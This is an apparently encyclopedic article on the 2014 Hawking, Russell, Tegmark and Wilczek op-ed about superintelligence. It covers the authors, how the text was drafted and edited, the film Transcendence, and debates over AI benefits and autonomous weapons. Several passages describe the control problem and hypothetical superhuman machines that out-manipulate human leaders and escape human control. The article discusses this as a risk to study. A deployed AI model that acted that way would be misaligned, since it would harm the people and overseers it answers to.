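# The 2014 Op-Ed on Superintelligence by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

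## The article, its authors and the state of AI in spring 2014

In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a short opinion article about artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that machines more intelligent than people are physically possible, that building them could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that hardly anyone was doing serious research on what would determine which. The first version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), appeared in the Huffington Post, an American news site, around the weekend of 18 April, when the science-fiction film *Transcendence* opened in the United States. *Stephen Hawking*, a lightly edited version, appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May, under a headline that named only the most famous of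 the four.

### What the four wrote

The article is roughly 600 words long. It opens by warning that people who have just watched Johnny Depp turn into a computer on film will be tempted to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, which the authors think could be "our worst mistake in history". They say AI research is progressing rapidly, and cite self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistants on people's phones. They call these mere symptoms of an "IT arms race" driven by unprecedented investment, and think the coming decades will probably make such achievements look small.

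The authors next discuss the benefits of AI. They argue that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it, though they assume most people would first want to end war, disease and poverty. Creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", they write, but it might also be the last unless people learn how to avoid the risks.

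They group those risks by how soon they might arise. In the near term, militaries are considering autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. The op-ed mentions calls for a treaty to ban such weapons. In the medium term, AI may bring both great wealth and great dislocation to the economy, a point taken from *The Second Machine Age* by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Further ahead, they see no fundamental limit to what AI could achieve. No physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, and a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, out-manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. They write that AI's short-term impact depends on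 who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all.

In the next passage, which became the most quoted, the authors imagine a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it will leave the lights on, they say, but that is more or less how it is treating AI. They complain that little serious research goes on outside four non-profit institutes: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark had just co-founded. They end by asking every reader to consider what can be done now to improve the odds.

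The op-ed argues few of its claims at length. The passage on physics and self-improvement contains a chain of reasoning, and the passage on benefits contains a looser one. The passage on aliens is an analogy. Most of the rest is assertion, which is perhaps all that 600 words on a news site allow, so a reader in 2014 had to rely heavily on the authors' reputations.

### The authors

Hawking, the best-known living physicist, was director of research at Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics. His work on quantum gravity had won him a Fundamental Physics Prize in 2012. Wilczek, a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for his work on the strong nuclear force. Tegmark, also a physics professor at MIT, had written *Our Mathematical Universe* and did much of the organising for the article.

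Of the four, only Russell worked in AI. He was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had co-written the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. The Carnegie Council (2020) called the book "hugely influential" when introducing him on its podcast. Many of the people building AI systems in 2014 had learned the subject from it.

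Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. The other three were physicists, who could say with authority that no law of nature limits intelligence to brains. But whether self-driving cars and phone assistants were early signs of something far larger was a question about AI, on which the physicists were well-informed outsiders. The article's technical credibility therefore rested largely on Russell, the author newspaper readers were least likely to recognise.

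The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Russell seven weeks before the article came out. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014) reports that he expected the effects of powerful AI to be large and "likely positive on balance", with a very wide spread of possible outcomes. He thought the case for putting off the question had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because progress had sped up in many parts of the field and a company could gain billions from a marginal improvement in an algorithm. He also compared AI with nuclear weapons, since as soon as somebody has it, others will compete to build and use better versions, perhaps faster than regulators can follow. The article takes recognisably the same position, though the interview is drier. Russell thought his colleagues misjudged the trade-off, because reckless deployment would forfeit the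 benefits they were working for, but he did not want AI research to stop.

In a notice of 6 May, the University of Cambridge (2014) described Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. Tegmark also had a role at FLI, so the authors had links to at least two of the four institutes they praised. Neither newspaper text mentions these links, though they do not make the praise wrong.

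### The film

The film *Transcendence* prompted the article. Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher who wants to build a machine with more brainpower than all the humans who have ever lived put together (Corliss, 2014, *Transcendence Has Only Artificial Intelligence*). A member of an anti-technology group shoots him with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn helps copy his mind into a computer, then connects it to the internet, where it grows. The digital Caster buys up a failing desert town, builds a vast laboratory beneath it and performs miracles, such as giving sight to a man blind from birth. He can also enter and control the people he has healed. Morgan Freeman plays Joseph Tagger, an old friend and fellow scientist who comes to fear Caster and joins the FBI in trying to stop him. The article's first sentence refers to the two characters' "clashing visions"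 of the future. The film ends with a computer virus that kills Caster and shuts down the world's networks.

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek also borrow the word "transcendence" from the script, where Caster uses it for the moment when machine intelligence outstrips human intelligence. They say that events might play out differently from the film, and the difference is bigger than that remark suggests. Caster is an uploaded human being, with a man's memories and love for his wife, and much of the plot concerns whether he is still himself. The machines in the article's long-term passage have no human original, so that question doesn't arise, which makes the worry about controlling them harder to show on screen.

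The film was a poor vehicle for the op-ed's argument. It took about $103 million worldwide against a budget of up to $150 million, and most critics disliked it. Corliss found it provocative but ponderous. In his *Sight & Sound* review, *Transcendence*, Atkinson (2014) complained of "vast plot holes" but was glad that a mainstream film had dared to question whether virtual life is good. He predicted that everyone would forget the film within a few years. The Independent printed its version of the op-ed a week after the British release on 25 April, so the authors were asking readers to take seriously an idea that most of them had just seen reviewers laugh at.

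### AI as readers knew it

The article's examples were familiar and give a fair picture of what interested newspaper readers thought AI was in 2014.

In spring 2014, "self-driving cars" mainly meant Google's. On 28 April, between the two versions of the article, the company published an update, *The latest chapter for the self-driving car*, reporting nearly 700,000 miles of autonomous driving. Its software could track hundreds of objects at once, including a stop sign held by a crossing guard. Almost all of those miles were on freeways. *Google: Driverless cars are mastering city streets* (Associated Press, 2014) cites a company spokeswoman's figure of a little more than 10,000 miles on city streets. Most of these were in Google's home town of Mountain View, California, which the company had mapped in great detail. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The cars still had trouble with rain,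 fog, right turns on red, and the small gestures drivers use to let one another merge. At four-way stops they sometimes waited while human drivers edged out ahead. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had promised the public access to the technology by 2017, but an industry analyst interviewed by the Associated Press expected 2025.

The quiz-show champion was Watson, a room-sized IBM computer that in February 2011 beat the two most successful *Jeopardy!* players in the show's history. In *Jeopardy!* the host reads out a clue, often a punning or roundabout one, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains that engineers filled the machine with encyclopedias, dictionaries, novels and other texts, and that it had no internet connection during play. For each clue it ran hundreds of separate algorithms, which proposed answers, looked for supporting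 evidence and scored the results. The more algorithms independently reached the same answer, the higher the machine's confidence, and it pressed the buzzer only when that confidence was above a certain level. The process took about three seconds. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Its most famous mistake was to answer Toronto instead of Chicago on a clue about American cities, which a child who knew that Toronto is in Canada would not have done. Watson's answer was followed by five question marks to show its low confidence.

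The assistants were the AI that people had on their phones. Siri, which Apple had built into its phones in 2011, took spoken commands. Google Now, from 2012, was meant to anticipate what its user would want. Nield (2014), in *Personal digital assistants, rise up!*, gives the example of someone who goes to the gym every Monday evening and soon finds directions waiting on the screen. Cortana had been public for barely two weeks when the Huffington Post article named it as a landmark. Microsoft (2014) had shown it to developers on 2 April, and in early May only a test version was available, in the United States. The advantages over its rivals that Nield lists were modest. Cortana could track a flight, where Siri returned a web search, and it could change a phone's wi-fi setting, which Google Now could not.

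None of these systems could do another's job. Watson, for example, could not drive a car. A sceptical reader could reasonably have asked what a flight tracker has to do with machines that out-manipulate human leaders, and the article's only real answer is the pace of investment.

The op-ed left out better evidence of progress, which came from deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. In 2012 deep learning cut the error rate in the leading image-recognition contest from about 26 to about 15 per cent. In December 2013 the London company DeepMind reported a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen, and played three of them better than an expert human. Google bought the company the following month. Today's AI systems descend from this line of work and hardly at all from Watson. The op-ed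 was therefore right that progress was accelerating, but its examples only partly reflected the work responsible.

### The vocabulary

The long-term part of the article rests on a handful of ideas that were already old among specialists and new to almost everyone else.

A *superintelligence* is an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same definition in the 1990s in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and argued for expecting such machines within the first third of the twenty-first century. A chess computer that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one field, but a system that did better physics than Wilczek and negotiated better than any diplomat would be a candidate. The word appears in the April headline,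 but the text of the May version uses "superhuman intelligence" instead.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid chain of improvement. Suppose the first such machine needs twelve months to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. The design times are then 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. This acceleration depends on the assumption that the design time halves with each generation. If each step were instead as hard for the new machine as the last step was for the old one, progress would continue at a steady pace.

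Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name *singularity* for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. An economist can make a decent guess at car sales ten years out by extending present trends, but beyond the singularity she would have to guess what minds cleverer than her own would invent. People use the term loosely. *Expert Comment*, a response to Hawking's remarks on AI by the computer scientist Reid, defines it as the point where AI exceeds both human intellectual capacity and human control. This definition adds a loss of control to Vinge's unpredictability, though people might in principle keep control of a machine whose discoveries they could not predict.

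An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The article uses the phrase only in the name of the Cambridge centre, but its remark that the biggest event in history might also be the last expresses the same idea.

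The *control problem* is how to ensure that a machine more capable than people still does what people want. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is capable enough, it will turn everything within reach into paperclips, including its owners, without malice or malfunction, because its goal includes no reason to stop. According to GiveWell, Russell thought the difficulty arose whether people wrote a goal down or taught it through rewards, since somebody still has to specify what earns the reward.

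Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made these terms widely known, came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. Many readers had first come across these ideas that spring in the op-ed, which discussed a Johnny Depp film.

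## How the authors were brought together and the text was written

Frank Wilczek suggested the article, Max Tegmark organised it and probably wrote most of the first draft, and Stuart Russell supplied two of its best-known lines. The evidence comes from books that Tegmark and Russell published three and five years later, a few journalists' reports, and things both men had written or said before April 2014. Those earlier statements are the most reliable evidence because nobody could adjust them afterwards.

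### The founding of the Future of Life Institute

Tegmark (2017) gives the fullest account in *Life 3.0*, a popular book about the future of AI. He had worried since the age of fourteen, when he learned about the nuclear arms race, that technology was growing in power faster than people were learning to manage it. He included a chapter on the subject in *Our Mathematical Universe*, which is mostly about physics. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he had seriously considered what he could do about it himself.

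Tegmark spent that January travelling to promote the book, and on the trip he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit organisation. On 22 January, over dinner in Santa Cruz, they persuaded the physicist Anthony Aguirre to join them. The following week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, just after Google had bought it, and left thinking that the company might succeed in its aim to "solve intelligence". The next evening he explained the plan to Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who agreed within an hour to give up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, was the last to join the group, over sushi at the Tegmarks' house, probably in early February.

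In *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, the notes to a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2022) date the resolution to 1 January 2015, a year later than Tegmark does. They also say it led to the Future of Life Institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico. But that conference opened on 2 January 2015, according to the institute's *Our history*. A conference of leading AI researchers could not have been organised in a day, so Tegmark's own date must be right.

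FLI held its first meeting at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014, with about thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area. They talked about biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI, but broadly agreed that the institute's first big goal should be to make AI safety research respectable among mainstream researchers. Wilczek proposed that they start with an op-ed to make the subject "harder to ignore".

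Joel Achenbach of the Washington Post gave a slightly different account in December 2015. According to his article, part of which ran in The Week as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, 33 people met at Tegmark's home in April 2014 and decided there to form the institute. He and Tegmark give similar attendance figures, so they are probably describing the same meeting. March is the likelier month because the op-ed was online by about 19 April. An April meeting would have left less than three weeks for Tegmark to recruit two co-authors, for the four of them to revise the text repeatedly, and for several newspapers to reject it. That is possible, but it would have been fast for four busy professors. The group met regularly, so Achenbach may have been thinking of a later meeting.

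FLI gives May 2014 as its founding date. Tegmark and his co-founders celebrated its incorporation on 23 May and held a public launch at MIT the next day. So when the op-ed named FLI as one of four places doing serious research on AI risk, the institute was a few months old at most, had no paid staff, and had not yet held its launch. Tegmark describes the op-ed as its first project. FLI's place on the list therefore reflected what it intended to do, which bears a little on the complaint about research.

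### Finding the co-authors

Tegmark asked Hawking, whom he calls a physics colleague, and Russell to co-author the article, and both agreed. Tegmark and Russell, whose influence on the text is clearest, first met in a Paris café in June 2014, about two months after the article came out.

Tegmark and Russell, like Hawking, were advisers to CSER. The University of Cambridge reported that the three had joined Wilczek in a call for more research, and CSER's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, a one-sentence notice about the article, says much the same. Both notices followed the op-ed, but GiveWell had already listed Russell as a member of CSER's board in its notes of 28 February, so at least his tie to CSER was older. Tallinn, who was now funding FLI, had co-founded CSER in 2012. Tegmark does not say that the Cambridge connection led him to Russell, but it would be an obvious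 route, since very few prominent AI researchers had publicly attached their names to the subject in 2014.

Some early readers of the op-ed noticed that Hawking, Russell and Wilczek were also on FLI's scientific advisory board. Tegmark was recruiting that board during the same months, and he may well have asked people to join it and sign the article at about the same time. The actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, the co-star mentioned in the op-ed's first sentence, also lent their names to the institute.

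Russell changed his approach when he agreed to the op-ed. When GiveWell interviewed him in February, he had a less public plan. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework for studying AI risk, and that the best remedy might be a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen of them. After the retreat and a few years of work, government science funders might provide money, but they were unlikely to do so sooner. He also thought many colleagues saw talk of risk as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. An article tied to a Hollywood film and carrying Stephen Hawking's name was likely to strengthen that impression, but Russell evidently decided the publicity was worth it.

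Everyone who has described the making of the op-ed says that Tegmark organised it. Achenbach writes that Tegmark put it together and lined up three illustrious co-authors. *Cosmic Quest*, an earlier interview by Naff, introduced him as the man who had recently rallied Hawking and other luminaries. It appeared in the American Humanist Association's magazine before 8 June 2014. A column in Scientific American went further and traced the warnings of Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates to Tegmark's initiative. These reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Naff and Achenbach had both spoken to Tegmark and may have been repeating him. Still, Tegmark's own account is not especially flattering to him, since he credits Wilczek with the idea and admits that the newspapers did not want the op-ed.

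### What Tegmark had already written

On 13 January 2014, during the book tour, Tegmark published a short essay, *Humanity in Jeopardy*, in the Huffington Post. It already contained most of the op-ed's passage on the long term.

In January Tegmark wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles" from being put together into something that computes better than a brain, and the op-ed uses the same words. He credited Irving Good with realising in 1965 that superhuman machines could design even better ones, then discussed Vinge's singularity. The op-ed mentions the two men in the same order. Tegmark also predicted that whoever or whatever controlled such technology would outsmart the financial markets, out-invent human researchers and out-manipulate human leaders. The op-ed repeats this list and adds weapons that people cannot understand. Both texts say that all this could be the best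 or worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

These four similarities are too many, in a text of about 600 words, to be coincidences or ideas common among people who worried about AI. In early May 2014, before any of the authors had described the writing, at least one reader guessed that Tegmark had taken the initiative and drafted the text, because an earlier piece of his was so similar in content and style. He had no inside information, so his guess adds no new evidence, but it shows how visible the resemblance was.

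Tegmark's later writing resembles the op-ed. The list of outsmarting and out-inventing, including the weapons, appears almost unchanged in *Life 3.0*. He also often argues from what physics does not forbid. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge, Tegmark (2015) wrote that no law of physics prevents people from building "even more intelligent quark blobs", and he told Naff that nothing in the laws of physics stops life from spreading beyond the Earth. Another clue is the name "Irving Good", which appears in both the op-ed and *Life 3.0*, while Russell's lecture slides have "I. J. Good", as most computer scientists would write it.

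A co-author's later use of a phrase is weak evidence by itself that he wrote it, because co-authors pick up each other's phrases. In the Edge essay, Tegmark also warned against running unprepared toward "the biggest event in human history", which was probably Russell's line. The January essay is stronger evidence because it came first.

The op-ed left out a spending proposal from the January essay. Tegmark had argued that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within our lifetime, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. For the United States alone, that would have been about $175 billion a year, more than five times the budget of the National Institutes of Health, for a field that then employed perhaps a few dozen people. The reasoning is also shaky, because how much to spend on a danger depends on how far the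 money would reduce it, and there is no general rule that the share of income should equal the probability. A 1 per cent risk of extinction might justify spending far more than 1 per cent of GDP if researchers knew how to remove it, and very little if they had no idea where to start.

Dropping the figure made the op-ed easier to defend, but it also left the authors with no proposal. They end by asking all of us to consider what we can do, whereas the essay at least gave readers a number they could dispute.

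The op-ed also left out a date that Tegmark had mentioned in January, when he cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would surpass people by 2045 and noted that many experts doubted it. The op-ed gives no year, referring only to "the coming decades", but its story about aliens implies a rough date because they announce that they will arrive "in a few decades". In Russell's lecture version the aliens need thirty to fifty years, which counted from 2014 gives 2044 to 2064, a range that just includes Kurzweil's date. The analogy works only if superintelligence is coming on roughly that schedule, so the op-ed still depends on a forecast, even though it omits the explicit one that its authors could have been asked to defend.

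### What Russell added

The January essay has no counterpart to the op-ed's two most memorable lines: the claim that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, and the message from the aliens.

Both lines appear in Russell's undated lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. One slide has the line that success would be "the biggest event in human history" and that it's important that it not be the last. Another shows an e-mail to humanity from a superior alien civilisation, warning that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity's automatic out-of-office reply. The slides quote a magazine's prediction from 2014, and in June 2015 Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported a recent lecture by Russell under the same title. The slides are therefore almost certainly later than the op-ed,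 so they don't show whether Russell had the lines first or borrowed them from it.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that by 2013 he had become convinced that the consequences of superhuman AI were possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he gave a talk on the subject at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including a visit from a superior alien civilisation and the invention of superintelligent AI, and chose AI. He then asked the audience to imagine the uproar if such aliens announced that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and to compare it with the feeble response to the prospect of superintelligence. He ended by saying that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. Russell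 writes that the Huffington Post article included that sentence from his talk, and that the exchange of e-mails between the aliens and humanity was a later embellishment.

The idea of comparing AI to announced aliens looks like Russell's. He was recalling the talk almost six years later, but his account is specific, and Tegmark has never claimed the lines for himself. GiveWell's notes of February 2014 mention neither the aliens nor the "biggest event", but this is weak evidence against Russell's account because the notes summarise the main points of a conversation about research and funding, and a summary is likely to leave out a joke. The op-ed's reply about leaving the lights on is in neither the talk as he describes it nor the slides, and any of the four could have written it.

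Russell may also have contributed some of the plainer sentences near the start. The authors attribute recent progress to an "IT arms race", unprecedented investment and an increasingly mature theoretical foundation. Russell had talked to GiveWell in February about such a race, with billions at stake. One of his slides is headed "An industry arms race" and comes just after a list of AI's solid theoretical foundations. These sentences read like the remarks of someone who had worked in AI for decades, whereas the January essay was a physicist's argument about what is possible in principle.

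The sentence on autonomous weapons supports the same conclusion. The op-ed describes weapons that "choose and eliminate" their targets, and names the UN and Human Rights Watch as advocates of a ban. GiveWell's notes refer to drones that "acquire and eliminate" human targets, and list the UN, Human Rights Watch and one smaller group as supporters of a ban. Both are wrong about the UN, which as a body had not called for a ban by early 2014, although an independent expert reporting to its Human Rights Council had recommended a moratorium the year before. Two texts with the same error usually have a common source, and Russell is the obvious one here. The notes are GiveWell's paraphrase, though, so the shared word "eliminate" may be a coincidence.

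Neither Tegmark nor Russell credits Hawking or Wilczek with any particular sentence, and nothing in the wording points to either man, though the article was Wilczek's idea. Wilczek may have contributed to the passage on weapons, since he spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons at FLI's launch, according to the announcement by Tegmark (2014), *FLI launch event @ MIT*. The launch came five weeks after publication, and the institute was already using the op-ed as its programme. Wilczek's talk matched the op-ed's near term, Andrew McAfee's on economic bounty and disparity its medium term, and Tallinn's on long-term AI and the singularity its long term. The announcement also lists a discussion of how to "improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks", which is how the op-ed ends.

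### From rejection to the front page

After many edits, the authors offered the piece to the New York Times, which rejected it, as did many other American newspapers. Tegmark does not say why, but editors may have thought the subject fanciful or noticed, as readers later did, that the article contains very little argument. The authors instead published it through Tegmark's blog account at the Huffington Post, where he had published the January essay. This was a large step down from the Times, since the site at the time ran thousands of unpaid contributors' posts with little editing. But its founder, Arianna Huffington, wrote back that she was "thrilled to have it!" and put it at the top of the front page. The site filed the page under Hawking's name.

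Tegmark never mentions *Transcendence* in his account of all this. Wilczek made his suggestion a month before the film opened, for unrelated reasons, and the film takes up very little of the text: the opening sentence, a remark that events might play out differently from the movie, and the borrowed word "transcendence". Cutting all three would leave the argument intact. So the authors quite possibly added the references late, to give editors a reason to run the piece that week. They may also have had the release date in mind from the start, since the studio had announced it long before.

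Russell dates the publication to 19 April 2014, a Saturday. That agrees with the text, which says the film opens "this weekend", and with the earliest copies. By 22 April two bloggers had reposted it, one under the original title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and the other as *We should take Skynet seriously*. Both list the authors as Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek. The Independent listed Russell second and Tegmark third. This order is alphabetical and was already used in the biographical notes at the end of the April version, so the change has no special significance.

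### The two versions

The most complete copy of the April text is *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), a repost from 21 May. Comparing it with the version in The Independent shows that somebody edited the article line by line but barely changed its substance.

| Passage | April version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the idea | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| Autonomous weapons | "for example"; weapons that choose "their own targets" | no "for example"; "targets" |
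| The aliens | "a text message" | "a message" |
| The stakes | "best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity" | "best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history" |
| Where research happens | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| CSER's name | "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk" | "Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" |
| Who should act | "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

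Most of these changes look like the work of a British sub-editor. The spelling changes, "differently than" becomes "differently from", and a clumsy "what can we do now" in the last sentence becomes "what we can do now". The editor also corrected the name of CSER, which the April version had wrong even though three of the four authors were on the centre's advisory board. That mistake suggests that nobody checked the text very carefully before it went online.

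A few cuts affect the meaning. The April version gave autonomous weapons as an example of a near-term danger, but without "for example" they read as the only one. Half of the complaint was that the four institutes were tiny, and without the word "small" a reader of the May version could easily imagine four well-staffed research centres. The cut in the final sentence matters less than it seems to. The April version mentioned "scientists, industrialists and generals", the people with the most power over AI, even if only to add that everyone else should think about it too, whereas the May version addresses its appeal to nobody in particular.

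The headline changed most. In April it was about complacency, which the authors criticized in both experts and the public. The Independent replaced it with a question about whether we are taking AI seriously enough, and put the question in quotation marks after Hawking's name, although that sentence appears in neither version of the article. The line beneath credited "a group of leading scientists", but other newspapers followed the headline.

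## The promised benefits and the nearer risks of weapons and lost jobs

The article's points about curing disease, banning a class of weapons and losing jobs to software would stand even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Readers in 2014 could judge them without a view on self-improving machines, and the twelve years since have tested them more directly than the article's long-term predictions.

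### Whether more intelligence would end war, disease and poverty

Hawking and his co-authors argue for the benefits in one sentence, which begins with civilisation as a product of intelligence and ends with the eradication of war, disease and poverty. Its last clause, that ending all three would be "high on anyone's list", only describes what people want. The clause supports the claim that the benefits are potentially huge only if AI could help end war, disease and poverty, so the argument also assumes, without saying so, that a shortage of intelligence is what keeps them going.

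The remark about civilisation doesn't supply that step. Intelligence went into everything people have built, but so did labour, energy and a general willingness to obey laws. The question is how much extra intelligence would add while everything else stays scarce. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, framed it this way in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but he was much less confident about its effect on peace.

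Disease is the op-ed's best example of a problem AI could help solve. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work or aren't safe, and these failures come largely from a lack of knowledge. Rentosertib, a drug for a usually fatal scarring of the lungs, shows what AI could contribute by 2025. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. It normally takes several years. Xu and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial in China that gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses for twelve weeks. Patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could forcibly breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than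 twenty people, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The same drug also shows why an end to disease would not come quickly. Insilico had its molecule by early 2021, and more than four years passed before the results of this small trial appeared. AI systems settled a string of famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for trial results from patients. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from getting hospitals, firms and governments to use it, which they expect to take decades. An optimist can answer that better predictions of which drugs will work would still help a great deal. If three candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs. That seems largely right, and it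 makes intelligence a major constraint on medicine, even if it doesn't determine how quickly any single drug is developed.

Poverty fits the argument less well. By the World Bank's count, roughly 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day in 2025. Even if they had no income, raising them to that line would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of what the world produces. That transfer requires no new invention, but voters in rich countries don't want to pay for it, and some governments in poor countries would not pass the money on.

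The best reply is that most people who escaped poverty did so through economic growth, which depends on know-how. AI might spread that know-how cheaply. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by De Simone and colleagues, describes a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school pupils chosen by lottery spent six weeks of after-school sessions working with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who were not chosen, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 62 per cent of the comparison group. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra teaching.

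War is the hardest case for the authors. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two governments may fight even when both know a settlement would leave them both better off. Each has a reason to bluff about its strength, and neither can be sure the other will keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts. AI might make bluffing harder, for instance by helping inspectors count missiles. It is less clear how AI would make a rival's promises believable, especially if the rival has AI too. Besides, the first use of AI the authors mention after the benefits is in new weapons.

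Russell had told GiveWell that society would tolerate advanced AI, as with nuclear power, only if people saw it as safe. The article omits this condition. The comparison is good because engineers knew how to build reactors by the 1950s, yet several countries later gave them up after accidents elsewhere. Including the point would have connected the benefits to the risks, since a serious accident could also deprive people of the promised cures.

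### Who had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons

The authors were right that Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty ban. In November 2012 it published a report, *Losing Humanity*, with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Announcing the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a treaty that would "absolutely prohibit" developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, and for national laws with the same aim.

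The UN as a body had made no such call. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had recommended a moratorium. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council but do not speak for it or for the UN's member states. In his April 2013 report to the council, Heyns wanted every country to stop testing, producing, transferring, deploying or using such weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to propose that framework within a year.

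Heyns deliberately left open what should follow the moratorium. He worried that tireless machines might make low-level war permanent, and that letting them kill people would devalue life. But he accepted that they might be able to comply with the laws of war in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. He put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them, and praised a 2012 Pentagon directive that blocked such weapons unless officials followed certain procedures. His position was much more cautious than Human Rights Watch's.

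Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, did not go as far as Heyns. Just Security, a website on national security law, published extracts from his November 2013 report on protecting civilians. Ban asked whether it was morally acceptable to delegate lethal decisions to machines, and who would be responsible if a machine's actions amounted to a war crime. He wanted discussion to begin immediately, before anyone deployed the technology. But his recommendations on new weapons covered only the remotely piloted drones that armies already had.

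The mistake was easy to make. The South China Morning Post ran the headline *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*, which attributed Heyns's request to the whole organisation, although the article's first sentence attributed it to a UN expert. Human Rights Watch (2013) also urged governments to carry out "the UN call". Russell had probably picked up this shorthand before he spoke to GiveWell. Even so, anyone who read past the headline would have seen that the request was for a freeze, not a treaty ban. The error made a ban look much closer to official policy than it was, when very few governments supported one.

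The authors also left out that governments were about to discuss autonomous weapons, which would have helped their case. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that 117 countries agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts on the subject the following May. The meeting opened in Geneva on 13 May, twelve days after The Independent printed the article.

### The Geneva talks, 2014 to 2026

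The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans weapons such as blinding lasers. Representatives of 87 countries came to the first meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. Only five (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican) submitted statements in favour of a ban. Twenty winners of the Nobel Peace Prize supported one in an open letter. American officials called any talk of a ban premature, and the head of their delegation asked everyone to focus on where the technology was likely to go rather than on "images from popular culture".

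Delegates also disagreed about whether to ban the weapons. Supporters of a ban feared that weapons which spare the attacker's own soldiers would make attacks more likely and less discriminate. Others hoped that precise machines would kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, and several governments thought the existing laws of war were adequate. Many agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over each attack, but nobody had yet defined it. The phrase could describe a commander who approves every target, or one who approves an area and a type of vehicle and lets the machine find the targets.

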